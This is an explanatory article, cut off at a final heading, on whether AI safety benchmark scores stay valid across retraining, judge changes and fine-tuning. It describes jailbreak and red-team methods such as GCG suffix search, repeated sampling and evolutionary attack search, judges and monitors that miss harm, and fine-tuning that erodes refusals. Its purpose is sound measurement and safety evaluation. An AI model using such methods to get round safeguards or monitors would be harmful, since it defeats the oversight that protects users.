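# Do AI safety scores stay valid after retraining? Benchmark drift in safety and robustness testing

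## What does a safety score measure, and when can two scores be compared?

Developers of large language models test their systems for harmful behaviour and publish the results as scores. They usually use a safety benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the model's responses. AdvBench, one of the most widely reused, holds 520 harmful requests. A tester sends each request to the model, often after disguising or altering it, and a judge decides whether the response is harmful. The result is normally an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of harmful requests, that the judge decides produced the harmful behaviour the tester sought. A lower rate suggests a safer model but doesn't prove it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes how laboratories compare these scores with those of earlier model versions and cite them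 as evidence that a new model is fit for release. Regulators have begun to rely on the same scores.

All of this assumes that a score of 5% means the same thing this year as it did last year, and there is good reason to doubt this. Developers retrain both the models and the classifiers that filter and grade responses, attackers learn, and test prompts leak into training data. How each of these affects a score depends on how the score was produced.

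### The parts of a safety test

A safety test measures a checkpoint, which is one saved version of a model's weights (the numerical values that training adjusts). The same product name can cover many checkpoints in succession. A deployed product also often includes a guard classifier, a separate model that screens prompts or responses and blocks the harmful ones, so the public product and the weights alone are different systems to test.

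The prompts are harmful requests, such as asking for help building a phishing website. The attack is whatever the tester does to get an answer from a model that would otherwise refuse. It can be as simple as a role-play framing, or it can be an automated search such as GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which looks for a string of characters that makes the model more likely to comply when added after the request. The judge can be a person, a classifier, a language model with written grading instructions, or a short program that looks for phrases of refusal. The settings include the standing instructions that precede the user's message, the amount of randomness in the model's choice of words (its "temperature"), the maximum length of a response, and the number of tries per request.

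Kaur states that a harm rate is a property of the model together with the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the assumed attacker and the way the tester samples responses, not of the model alone. A tester can therefore change the rate without changing the model.

The choice of judge alone can change the ASR considerably. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, held the responses fixed and varied only the grading. They ran GCG on two models with public weights, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using all 520 AdvBench requests, and gave the resulting 1,040 responses to eight judges from earlier papers. For Llama-3, the ASR ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges disagreed about which model was weaker. The classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark, gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation classifier gave 3.5%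 and 7.7%. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found similar rates for the two models, 4.2% and 5.0%. These are one person's labels under one guideline, and Wan and colleagues treat them as a reference point, not as the truth.

The eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but when harmful responses are this rare, disagreement over the other 112 is enough to change the score by a factor of four. The score also depends on the cutoff. One judge graded harm from 1 to 5, and counting grades of 3 or more gave an ASR of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%. Readers could account for these differences if papers stated their criteria, but of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own.

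Seemingly minor test settings also change scores. In late 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore each tested Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. Their results differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The institutes compared code and logs and traced the gap to how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its output. After fixes, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%. GSM8K measures mathematical ability, not safety, but safety benchmarks use the same kind of testing software.

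A larger effect appeared on actual safety benchmarks. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, a pre-registered study posted on the forum LessWrong in 2026, gave five leading models the items of BBQ, a test of social bias. The models gave safe responses 83.0% of the time when the items were multiple-choice and 99.2% of the time when the same items were open questions. The gap between the best and worst model shrank from 8.4 points to under 2.5 in the open format. Two control tests suggest that more lenient grading of open answers doesn't explain the rise, since scores barely changed on a test of factual recall and fell by 9.2 points on MMLU, a general knowledge test. The study's software was built with the help of one of the tested models, but the conclusions hold when that model is excluded. Neither BBQ score has a better claim to be the real one, and a score reported without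 its format is hard to interpret.

Two scores can be comparable even if some parts of the tests differ, according to *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the successor to the network of safety institutes. Grading should always be comparable, with the same criteria and the same graders. The prompts and settings used to generate responses may sometimes differ, because a prompt that suits one model can hide what another is able to do. Evaluators should also record the model version, the provider, the judge's logs and whether safeguards were on or off. The guidance covers capability tests and excludes adversarial testing, so it applies to ASRs only by analogy.

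### Drift, saturation, contamination and shift

Benchmark drift is a change over time in what a benchmark's score means, caused by changes to the model, the judge, the prompts or the attacks. *The Wording Effect* (2026) instead uses "drift" to describe a model answering a question correctly in one phrasing and incorrectly in another, which can happen on the same day. *The Moving Target* (2026) uses it for changes in the scores themselves from one model release to the next. Benchmark drift can occur without any change in the score, which can stay at 5% for two years while what it measures changes.

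A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that their scores can't reliably distinguish them. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies, in a model's training data. It can raise the model's test score without improving its performance elsewhere. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or validate a classifier and the data it now classifies. For example, a judge that was accurate on short refusals might become less accurate when models start explaining their refusals at length.

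### What an attack success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) starts with an example from clinical trials. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, the figures matter because they estimate survival rates in a wider population, including future patients. An attack success rate (ASR) likewise uses test results to estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, but that probability has no definite value until someone has settled three questions.

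What Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model has three parts. The success criteria define what counts as an undesirable response to a given request. The distribution of goals specifies which harmful requests are of interest and in what proportions. The conditions of attack cover things such as the attacker's resources and access to the model. The benchmark's prompts are a sample used to represent the distribution of goals, and the judge is an often poor proxy for the success criteria.

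A comparison of attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying probabilities be worth comparing. The second, measurement validity, requires that each ASR measure the probability it is meant to estimate.

Two attack success rates can measure different things even when they come from the same study. A 2023 study by Huang and colleagues reported that its own attack, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of requests against Llama 2 13B-chat, while GCG succeeded on 31%. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and samples eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all. A scoring model then picks the most promising response, and the judge grades only that one. GCG got a single response per request. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of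 succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore very weak evidence of which attack is stronger.

Chouldechova and colleagues tested this on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 chat. The success rate for a single try stayed near 20% under almost all the settings, but the rate for at least one success in 49 tries rose steeply with the randomness of the output. In a further test, on another study's 160 requests, they only sampled 50 responses to each plain request at high temperature, and reached 83% on the 7B model. The best of 17 specialised attacks in that study had reached 88%, under a similar but not identical judge.

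Retesting a model with a different number of tries per request can change its attack success rate (ASR) even if the model hasn't changed. For example, if every request has a 5% chance of success per try, allowing ten tries instead of one raises the ASR from 5% to about 40%.

Chouldechova and colleagues use that set of 160 requests, which Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the large providers' usage policies, as an example of a failure of validity. Some of the requests are harmless on any sensible reading, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. In the political activities category, the original study reported an ASR above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented it as a breach of OpenAI's explicit prohibition. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests in that category with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly have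 broken the policy in one case, was borderline in seven, and was plainly permitted in two. A high score on such a list mostly measures a model's willingness to answer questions that the policy may well allow.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that running exactly the same test twice is neither sufficient nor necessary for comparing two scores. If the developers have trained on the benchmark between the two runs, the test no longer measures the same thing. And a fair assessment of toxic speech in Canada needs different procedures for English and French, under a common definition of toxicity.

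These conditions are demanding, and many published comparisons do not meet them. Kaur accepts this criticism but disagrees that safety benchmarks are nearly worthless. Even a modest test is informative about common harms. A model that produces harm on 1% of prompts has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a harmful response. Tests of similar size are less informative about rare harms. By the same calculation, a model that produces harm on 0.1% of prompts would pass all 520 prompts of an AdvBench-sized test about 59% of the time. I think the criticism and Kaur's defense of benchmarks are both right, because sample size affects how precisely a test estimates a quantity but not whether it is the right quantity to measure.

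### How a judge's errors enter the score

Of all the parts of the test, the judge is the one whose influence is easiest to write down. Let p be the true rate of harmful responses. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of harmless responses that it wrongly flags. Then, on average,

observed ASR = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

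The left-hand term counts harmful responses that the judge catches, and the right-hand term counts false alarms. If a model gives 1,000 responses and 50 are harmful, p is 5%. The table shows what happens if the judge's developer retrains the judge but the model doesn't change.

| | Judge before retraining | Judge after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| FPR | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Harmful responses flagged (of 50) | 45 | 40 |
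| Harmless responses flagged (of 950) | 19 | 95 |
| Observed ASR | 6.4% | 13.5% |

The reported rate of harm more than doubles, from 6.4% to 13.5%, even though the retrained judge catches fewer of the harmful responses. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by nineteen to one, so a small rise in the false alarm rate adds more flagged responses than the missed harmful ones remove. A significance test would not reveal that the difference comes from the judges. With 520 responses graded under each judge, the gap is nearly four standard errors, so the test would find it significant.

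*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The retrained judge in the table gives a score that is too high when the true rate is below one third and too low when it is above. This matters for models that rarely misbehave, because a model that never produced a harmful response would still score 10% with that judge, and further safety training could not lower the score.

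If one knows the judge's error rates, one can run the formula backwards:

p = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the judge before retraining, the correction gives (0.064 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.044 / 0.88 = 5%. For the judge after retraining, it gives (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.035 / 0.70, which is also 5%. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues adapt it to language-model judges and add confidence intervals.

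The correction is only as accurate as the error rates used in it. The tester has to measure those rates for the current judge on the responses being scored, by having people label a sample. Grading with the retrained judge but correcting with the earlier judge's error rates gives 13.1%, hardly better than no correction. Even a small error in the rates changes the result. If the tester puts the retrained judge's FPR at 0.08 instead of 0.10, the corrected rate is 7.6%; at 0.12 it is 2.2%. Estimating the FPR to within two percentage points either way takes roughly 860 human-labelled harmless responses. Lee and colleagues give a less demanding example, in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten points wide, but an interval that wide is of little use when the true rate is 5%.

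Lee and colleagues show that the correction for a judge's errors still works when the data shift, provided those errors depend only on whether a response is truly right or wrong. Under that condition, the judge's error rates could be measured once and reused for every model it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined the condition on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies every mistake. Reusing one model's error rates for both made the worse model appear better, with apparent confidence.

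The same reversal can happen in safety comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems are equally unsafe, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Its mistakes are mostly misses on one system and mostly false alarms on the other, so the systems score 46% and 60%. The guidance to use the same grader for every model is sound, but it doesn't guarantee comparable scores, because the grader's errors can differ between models.

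*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language-model judges that monitor transaction agents in commercial use, points out that a judge's report of 0% sets no upper limit on the true rate unless independent human labels are available. No formula can correct this result, which could mean that the model is safe or that the judge is missing nearly everything.

### A change in the model or a change in the measurement

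A safety score can change because the system responds differently to the same requests, for example after the developer retrains the model or puts a stricter guard classifier in front of it. The score can also change when every response stays the same, as in the table above. Only the first kind of change is a change in the system's safety, but the two look alike on a chart of scores over time. They can also cancel out, so a model that has become more harmful may keep its old score if the judge has become more lenient.

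Some changes in a score are hard to classify as either a change in safety or a change in measurement. Contamination changes the model and may improve its responses to the test prompts without improving its responses to other requests. A new attack leaves the model unchanged, but if real attackers can use it, the people who depend on the system are less safe than they were. In the terms of Chouldechova and colleagues, the conditions of attack have changed, so the new ASR estimates a different probability. Whether to call this a loss of safety depends on whether the original score was meant to support a claim about the attacks known at the time or about whatever attackers can do now. Few published scores come with a statement of which claim they are meant to support.

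Human judges' standards can also change over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models. They included only pairs of models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The increase also appeared among the same voters over time, and it remained after controls for the prompts and the website's interface. The stronger model in a pair still won the same share of the votes that picked a winner in 2024. The voters were judging general quality, not harm, so the figures do not transfer to safety scores. Still, they make it plausible that a ranking of models graded side by side will hold up better than an absolute rate.

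*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers a team that receives an alert when a language-model judge's scores for its commercial product fall. The team uses the judge through another company's interface, and the judge may have changed without notice, so the drop could reflect a worse product or a different judge. Having the judge regrade a fixed set of human-labelled responses can separate the two explanations. Those responses never change, so any change in their grades must come from the judge. Without this check, the team has to guess, and it may withdraw a sound product or dismiss a real decline as a change in the judge.

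## Does a safety score carry over to the next version of a model?

A safety score often stays in use after the developer has replaced the model it described. Buyers copy it into procurement reviews, and later readers apply it to the current model with the same product name. To check whether the old score still applies, testers can give successive versions the same test and see how much the scores change.

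Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions over those three months. Its performance changed more on a test of whether numbers were prime, where its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. Half of the 1,000 numbers were prime, and the June version answered "composite" 99.7% of the time, so its accuracy was close to chance. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to write out its reasoning. Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, so most of the original fall came from a change in how GPT-4 responded to it.

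An unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points to a check in the 2023 study, in which a single version gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. Any study of drift needs a baseline like this.

### Twelve open models on the same questions

*The Moving Target* reports an audit of models whose weights anyone can download. It covers three successive generations from each of four release lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma), for a total of twelve checkpoints. Every checkpoint answered the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks, in three phrasings. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, while CrowS-Pairs and BBQ test for social bias. ToxiGen contains toxic and harmless statements about minority groups, and XSTest mixes unsafe requests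 with safe ones that only look unsafe.

The audit's measure is the Score Drift Rate (SDR), the change in a benchmark score from one generation to the next:

SDR = 100 × (newer score − older score)

The scores are fractions between 0 and 1, averaged over the three phrasings, so the SDR is in percentage points. A negative value is a regression. Despite its name, the SDR doesn't adjust for the time between generations, which ranged from zero to about nine months. One example is the Qwen line, whose three models each have about 7 billion parameters.

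| Benchmark | Qwen1.5 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | SDR, 1.5 to 2 | SDR, 2 to 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 42.5% | 51.3% | 24.7% | +8.8 | −26.6 |
| BBQ | 40.7% | 65.0% | 43.0% | +24.3 | −22.0 |
| ToxiGen | 71.3% | 66.0% | 61.7% | −5.3 | −4.3 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 50.5% | 58.3% | 54.5% | +7.8 | −3.8 |
| XSTest | 74.2% | 65.5% | 63.7% | −8.7 | −1.8 |

Qwen2.5 scored 22 points lower on BBQ than Qwen2, so reusing the older score would have overstated the newer model's result. Comparing only the first and last models would have shown a gain of 2.3 points and missed both swings. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) warns of the same problem in a study of AI-written code. In three model lines, the gap between working code and secure code looked narrower in the newest version than in the first, but it had widened in between.

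The four lines have 40 such changes, with an average absolute size of 8.00 points. To estimate how much of this could be chance, the audit simulated 5,000 rounds in which all three generations of a line had the same underlying accuracy. The average change was 2.22 points across those rounds and below 3.30 in 99.9% of them. The simulation somewhat understates chance variation because it treats the three phrasings as independent evidence, although they reuse the same questions. If the extra phrasings added no information, chance would produce an average change of about 4 points, half of what the audit observed.

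Of the 40 changes, 19 (47.5%) were regressions. The average signed change was a gain of 2.3 points, so newer models did slightly better overall, but this average is little help in predicting any particular score. The size of the changes varied widely between model lines. Qwen's scores moved by 11.3 points on average and Mistral's by 3.7, which chance might explain under the more cautious assumption. Scores on the two safety benchmarks, ToxiGen and XSTest, moved by 6.4 points on average across all the lines.

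These figures support only limited conclusions. No model had more than 12 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. Four of the five benchmarks were non-standard variants. In the ToxiGen and XSTest variants, the models answered yes-or-no questions, and a program compared the answers with labels that the auditors had derived from the datasets by rule. These two tests provide little evidence of whether a model would itself write something harmful.

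The generations also differ in training data, fine-tuning and sometimes size, all at once. One of the eight steps between generations, from Yi-1.5-6B to Yi-1.5-9B, isn't an update in the usual sense, since the two sizes were released together. But size doesn't seem to be the main cause of the score changes, because the five steps between models of equal size have an average change of 7.68 points.

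The test settings may also have contributed to the drift. The auditors capped each response at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). One of the three phrasings asked for reasoning before the answer, and the program then took the last option letter it found. A newer model that reasons at greater length could reach the limit before answering, and the program could then record the wrong letter. This might account for part of Qwen2.5's sharp drop on TruthfulQA, but the auditors kept only totals, so nobody can check. Output limits and answer extraction caused the safety institutes' conflicting GSM8K scores.

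### Eight commercial models and two groups of raters

In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) had 26 red teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) write 726 adversarial prompts, half text-only and half combining text with an image. The researchers sent the prompts to four commercial models and later to the models' four successors. Human raters who didn't know which model they were reading graded each response from 1, "not at all harmful", to 5, "extremely harmful". They gave 82,256 ratings across the two phases.

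The study's main finding is that the ASR rose by 8 percentage points for GPT and 10 for Claude, and fell by 7 for Pixtral and 5 for Qwen, though the study writes these changes with a percent sign. The ASR for Claude roughly doubled. The results section gives much lower starting values for the older GPT and Claude models (under 7% and under 3%) than the appendix does, which would make the increases far larger. The appendix figures are more credible because they agree with the stated changes and are close to, but not exactly, what the counts of ratings give. The table shows the appendix figures beside two other quantities calculated from those counts.

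| Older model → newer model | ASR | Ratings of "moderately harmful" or worse | Ratings marked as default refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 15.2% → 12.7% | 62.8% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 → 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 5.7% → 8.2% | 12.9% → 1.4% |
| Pixtral 12B → Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 53.4% → 43.4% | 2.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen VL Plus → Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 30.9% → 26.9% | 31.1% → 40.0% |

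The ASR here corresponds to the share of ratings above the lowest grade, so it includes "mildly harmful", which the rating guide defines as having a minor, negligible impact. Mild ratings rose from 4.0% to 13.9% for GPT and from 4.9% to 11.0% for Claude. If only moderate or worse harm counts as a successful attack, GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still did worse than its predecessor.

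Different people graded the two generations, which complicates the comparison of those mild ratings. The first phase had 17 raters and the second had 12, and the statistical analysis lists 29 participants, so the groups apparently had no members in common. A stricter second group should have raised the rates for all four model lines, but two fell, so strictness can't explain the whole pattern. It could still explain part of the rise in ratings just above the lowest grade. Ford and colleagues could have measured the difference in strictness by having the second group regrade a sample of the older responses.

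The other complication is that the newer GPT and Claude models rarely gave a default refusal, a generic reply such as "I can't help with that". Most of GPT-4o's responses were default refusals. GPT-5 usually engaged with the prompt in some way, and raters found most of what it wrote harmless. But a substantive reply gives raters more to object to than a one-line refusal does, and is harder to grade. Exact agreement between raters fell from 79% on GPT-4o to 62% on GPT-5.

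This evidence doesn't clearly show that GPT-5 is the less safe model. Its responses received more ratings of mild harm, but "extremely harmful" ratings fell from 5.2% to 1.4%. An overall attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show this change in severity. The evidence for a decline in Claude's safety is stronger because the decline also appears at the higher cutoff, but it still depends on the two groups of raters having similar standards.

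### Newer models and different tests

Later studies confirm that scores move in both directions between versions of much more capable models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared three Anthropic models using the same 7,826 harmful requests, two kinds of automated attack and the same panel of five judge models. The attack success rate was 5.76% for Opus 4.8, 2.72% for Fable 5 and 8.19% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was a minor update by its version number, but carrying over the score from Fable 5 would have understated its rate by a factor of three.

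Some of that gap comes from empty replies, which can't be harmful. Fable 5 returned nothing to 44% of the attempts and Fable 5.1 to 24%. Among attempts that got a reply, an attack that repeatedly revises its prompt succeeded 9.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1. The gap remains large for a single persuasive rewording, which succeeded 0.7% of the time on Fable 5 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1. Franco also used a newer model to write the attacks on Fable 5.1, which might have raised its attack success rate. But a stronger attacker doesn't easily explain why the repeated attack's success rate on child-safety requests fell by almost half. Franco regards the direction of the overall change as reliable and its exact size as uncertain, which seems right.

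*V3AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 212 software tasks that each contained a risk, and used programs instead of judges to check whether harm had happened, such as a secret reaching an outside server. It counted a task as unsafe if harm occurred in any of four runs. It left out tasks whose harmless counterpart the agent couldn't complete reliably, so that an agent wouldn't seem safe just because it was incompetent. The share of unsafe tasks fell from 52.8% for Opus 4.6 to 20.9% for Opus 4.8, both running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It fell only from 70.4% for GPT-5.5 to 63.6% for GPT-5.6-Sol, both running in OpenAI's Codex.

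A change in grading can't explain these improvements, but other settings could have contributed. Codex ran the older GPT model at medium reasoning effort and the newer one at low effort. The software a model runs in can also affect its score more than a new model generation does. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, caused harm on 28.4% of tasks in one agent program and 77.0% in another. A coding model's score in one tool may therefore not hold in another.

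Whether a score appears to carry over also depends on which test one repeats. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, tested four generations of Google's Gemma with an evolutionary search, which keeps and varies the most successful attacks. The ASR was 21.3% for Gemma 1, 19.0% for Gemma 2, 33.7% for Gemma 3 and 12.3% for Gemma 4. *The Moving Target* covers the first three of these models and reports that, from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, the ToxiGen score changed by +1.5 points and the XSTest score by −0.8. Someone who repeated only those two tests would have seen little change between the two generations, although Mitra's ASR rose by almost 15 points.

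Mitra ran the search three times per model and doesn't claim statistical significance. The judge was a small model, and a larger one confirmed 34 of the 46 harmful labels it rechecked. An earlier version of the study counted every response that wasn't a refusal as a success, which put Gemma 3 at 68.7%. The four models ranked in the same order under both definitions of success, but their scores were very different.

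The study's control test suggests that static benchmarks can detect the rise and fall, although Mitra concludes that they would miss it entirely. The control sent the same 400 requests to each model, with no search, and gave ASRs of 5.2%, 5.2%, 11.3% and 4.6%. The increase at Gemma 3 is about three standard errors, so the fixed test detected it fairly well. Replaying old attacks was less effective. Attacks evolved against the other generations succeeded on Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time, compared with 33.7% for a fresh search. A tester who reran the attacks that had worked on Gemma 2 would have missed most of the new weakness in Gemma 3.

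Some studies find mostly small changes between versions. *HelpBench* (2026) tested advice on privacy, safety and security, and found changes of between −3% and +2% within model families, apart from a 16% improvement from Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.6 Plus. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) suggests that one version can reasonably represent its family's safety behaviour, at least for the generations it tested. It used ToxiGen to test whether models produced harmful content or refused harmless prompts. From Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B, harmful responses stayed below 0.12%, and needless refusals rose from 6.62% to 8.61%.

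This is the best evidence that scores carry over, but it is limited. Rates so close to zero have little room to fall, and a test that provokes almost no harm is unlikely to reveal much change in the models' defences. Hasan and Biswas also had few generations to compare and say that their data can't establish whether the stability will last. From Qwen1.5 to Qwen2.5, harmful responses on ToxiGen decreased slightly in their results, but accuracy on the audit's yes-or-no version of ToxiGen fell by almost ten points (see the table above). Both results can be correct, since recognising toxic text and declining to write it are different abilities.

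### One name can cover several models

All these comparisons assume that the tester knows when the model has changed, which is often not the case when the model is behind a company's interface. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares results for ChatGPT-5 from August and October 2025, when the model had the same name. In long conversations, harmful behaviours outnumbered helpful ones by about ten to one in August, and the ratio was about the reverse in October. Different teams ran the two tests, so different procedures may explain the change. But ChatGPT-4o scored about the same in both tests, which makes a change in ChatGPT-5 more likely.

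Changes like this may be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 commercial access points, over more than four months, for shifts in the probabilities that models assigned to their next word. The results suggest that undisclosed changes are pervasive, even where the model's weights are public. Such shifts don't necessarily affect safety, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked refusals directly and found that refusal rates changed over time in four of the five models monitored. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less than GPT-4.1, but it had not announced the fluctuations within particular topics.

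A score can therefore go out of date without a change in version number. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that, as a result, the model named in a regulatory compliance document may not be the one customers are using. For many commercial services, only the provider can say which checkpoint a score describes.

### Why the causes are hard to find

Some scores barely change between versions, but these studies offer no way to predict which scores will stay stable. A developer who wants to reuse an old score for a new model should therefore have to show that it still holds, most simply by repeating the test.

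Explaining a change in a safety score is much harder than detecting it. Mitra suggests that adding image processing to Gemma 3 may have disturbed its safety training, but lists other explanations that fit the data equally well. Google may have changed the mix of training data or the method of safety training, or the model may have become capable enough to give harmful answers that its predecessors couldn't. Gemma 4 also processes images and had the lowest ASR of the four, so image processing doesn't inevitably weaken safety. Feng and colleagues likewise caution that their comparisons don't isolate the effect of training, even when the tasks and software are matched. In one such comparison, 227 combinations of task and software led to harm with Opus 4.6 but not with Opus 4.8, while the reverse was true of only seven. This is convincing evidence of an improvement, but it doesn't show what Anthropic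 did to achieve it.

To find the cause, a researcher would need versions that differ in only one respect. Developers may have such intermediate checkpoints, but they seldom publish them. Outsiders can get closer to a controlled experiment by fine-tuning a single checkpoint themselves, as many customers do.

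## What does fine-tuning do to a safety score?

Many businesses fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset of their own, such as past customer-service replies. The developer's published score describes the original model. The fine-tuned copy is a new checkpoint, and it may be less safe even if the added data contains nothing harmful.

Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to answer harmful requests, as researchers showed in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. According to a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, ten harmful training examples were enough to make both models respond to most harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on several popular datasets with no harmful content also made models answer harmful requests significantly more often.

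Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning can weaken safety. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several proposed explanations, including that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and that it relies on a small share of the model's parameters. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for repairing fine-tuned models, says that training on a broad new task overwrites the part of the weights where safety is concentrated.

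### Harmless data and weaker refusals

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They used versions of Dolly and Alpaca, two common collections of everyday instructions and answers, without safety-related questions. They trained each model on each dataset five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the examples. After each of five passes through the data, they saved a checkpoint, gave it the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, and used a judge model to measure the share it fulfilled. In every case, that share was substantially higher than the original model's.

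To find out whether the new content or the training process was responsible, Fraser and colleagues trained Llama on its own answers to the same questions. It was far less harmful than when they trained it on the datasets' answers, so the content or format of the data seems to matter more than the process.

Fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, fulfilled fewer unsafe requests on average than the original. OpenAI checked each new model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, according to its log, and Fraser and colleagues suspect that it also adds safeguards during training or use. Findings about open models may therefore not apply to models fine-tuned through a company's service.

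Fine-tuning can also do more damage in some languages than in others. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, then used a guard classifier to grade its answers to 291 harmful requests. The share of Korean answers that the classifier flagged rose from 5.2% to 17.9%. A company that retested only in English would have missed this, because the English share rose by only 0.9 points, which is within the margin of error. The Korean share rose about as much when the researchers left Korean out of the training data.

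### How much depends on one training run

Scores varied among the five copies that Fraser and colleagues trained in the same way. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs fulfilled 73% of the unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another.

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes one copy normally and another with a new safety-preserving method, and the harmful share is 82% for the first and 73% for the second. The method might have worked, or the second copy might have had a lucky seed. Five draws from a normal distribution span about 2.3 standard deviations on average, so a range of nine points suggests a standard deviation of about 3.9 points between training runs. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 3.9 × √2, or about 5.5 points, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to about 11 points. Averaging five runs of each method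 reduces that margin to about 5 points. These figures come from the widest gap in the study, so a typical comparison needs a smaller margin, but a researcher with one run can't tell how large it should be.

Running the benchmark repeatedly on one checkpoint doesn't solve this problem. If R is the number of training runs and K the number of times the tester runs the benchmark on each, the variance of the average score is roughly

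variance = (variance between training runs) / R + (variance between repeated tests) / (R × K)

Repeating the test more times (raising K) reduces only the second term, but it is still useful because a model's answers also vary between runs. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a test with one response per prompt gives 7.6% of prompts the wrong label, safe or unsafe. Fraser and colleagues found that scores generally varied more between repeated tests for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama checkpoint, asked to insult Asian students, rebuked the user in one run and wrote a xenophobic attack in another.

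Randomness in training can also change the safety scores of models trained for safety, not only those fine-tuned on harmless data. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave 150 small models the same safety training, using two or more random orders of the examples for each underlying model. The order accounted for 19% of the variation in how often the models failed to refuse adversarial requests (95% interval, 11% to 37%). It had little effect on which prompts worked. Copies of the same underlying model trained in different orders had failure rates with a correlation of 0.984 across prompts.

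Repeated training runs can also make a finding more convincing. Nikkumbh and colleagues trained their model with three seeds, and the Korean rate rose all three times, by 14.1, 10.3 and 13.7 points. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly clear, though its size is uncertain.

### Conclusions that change with the benchmark and judge

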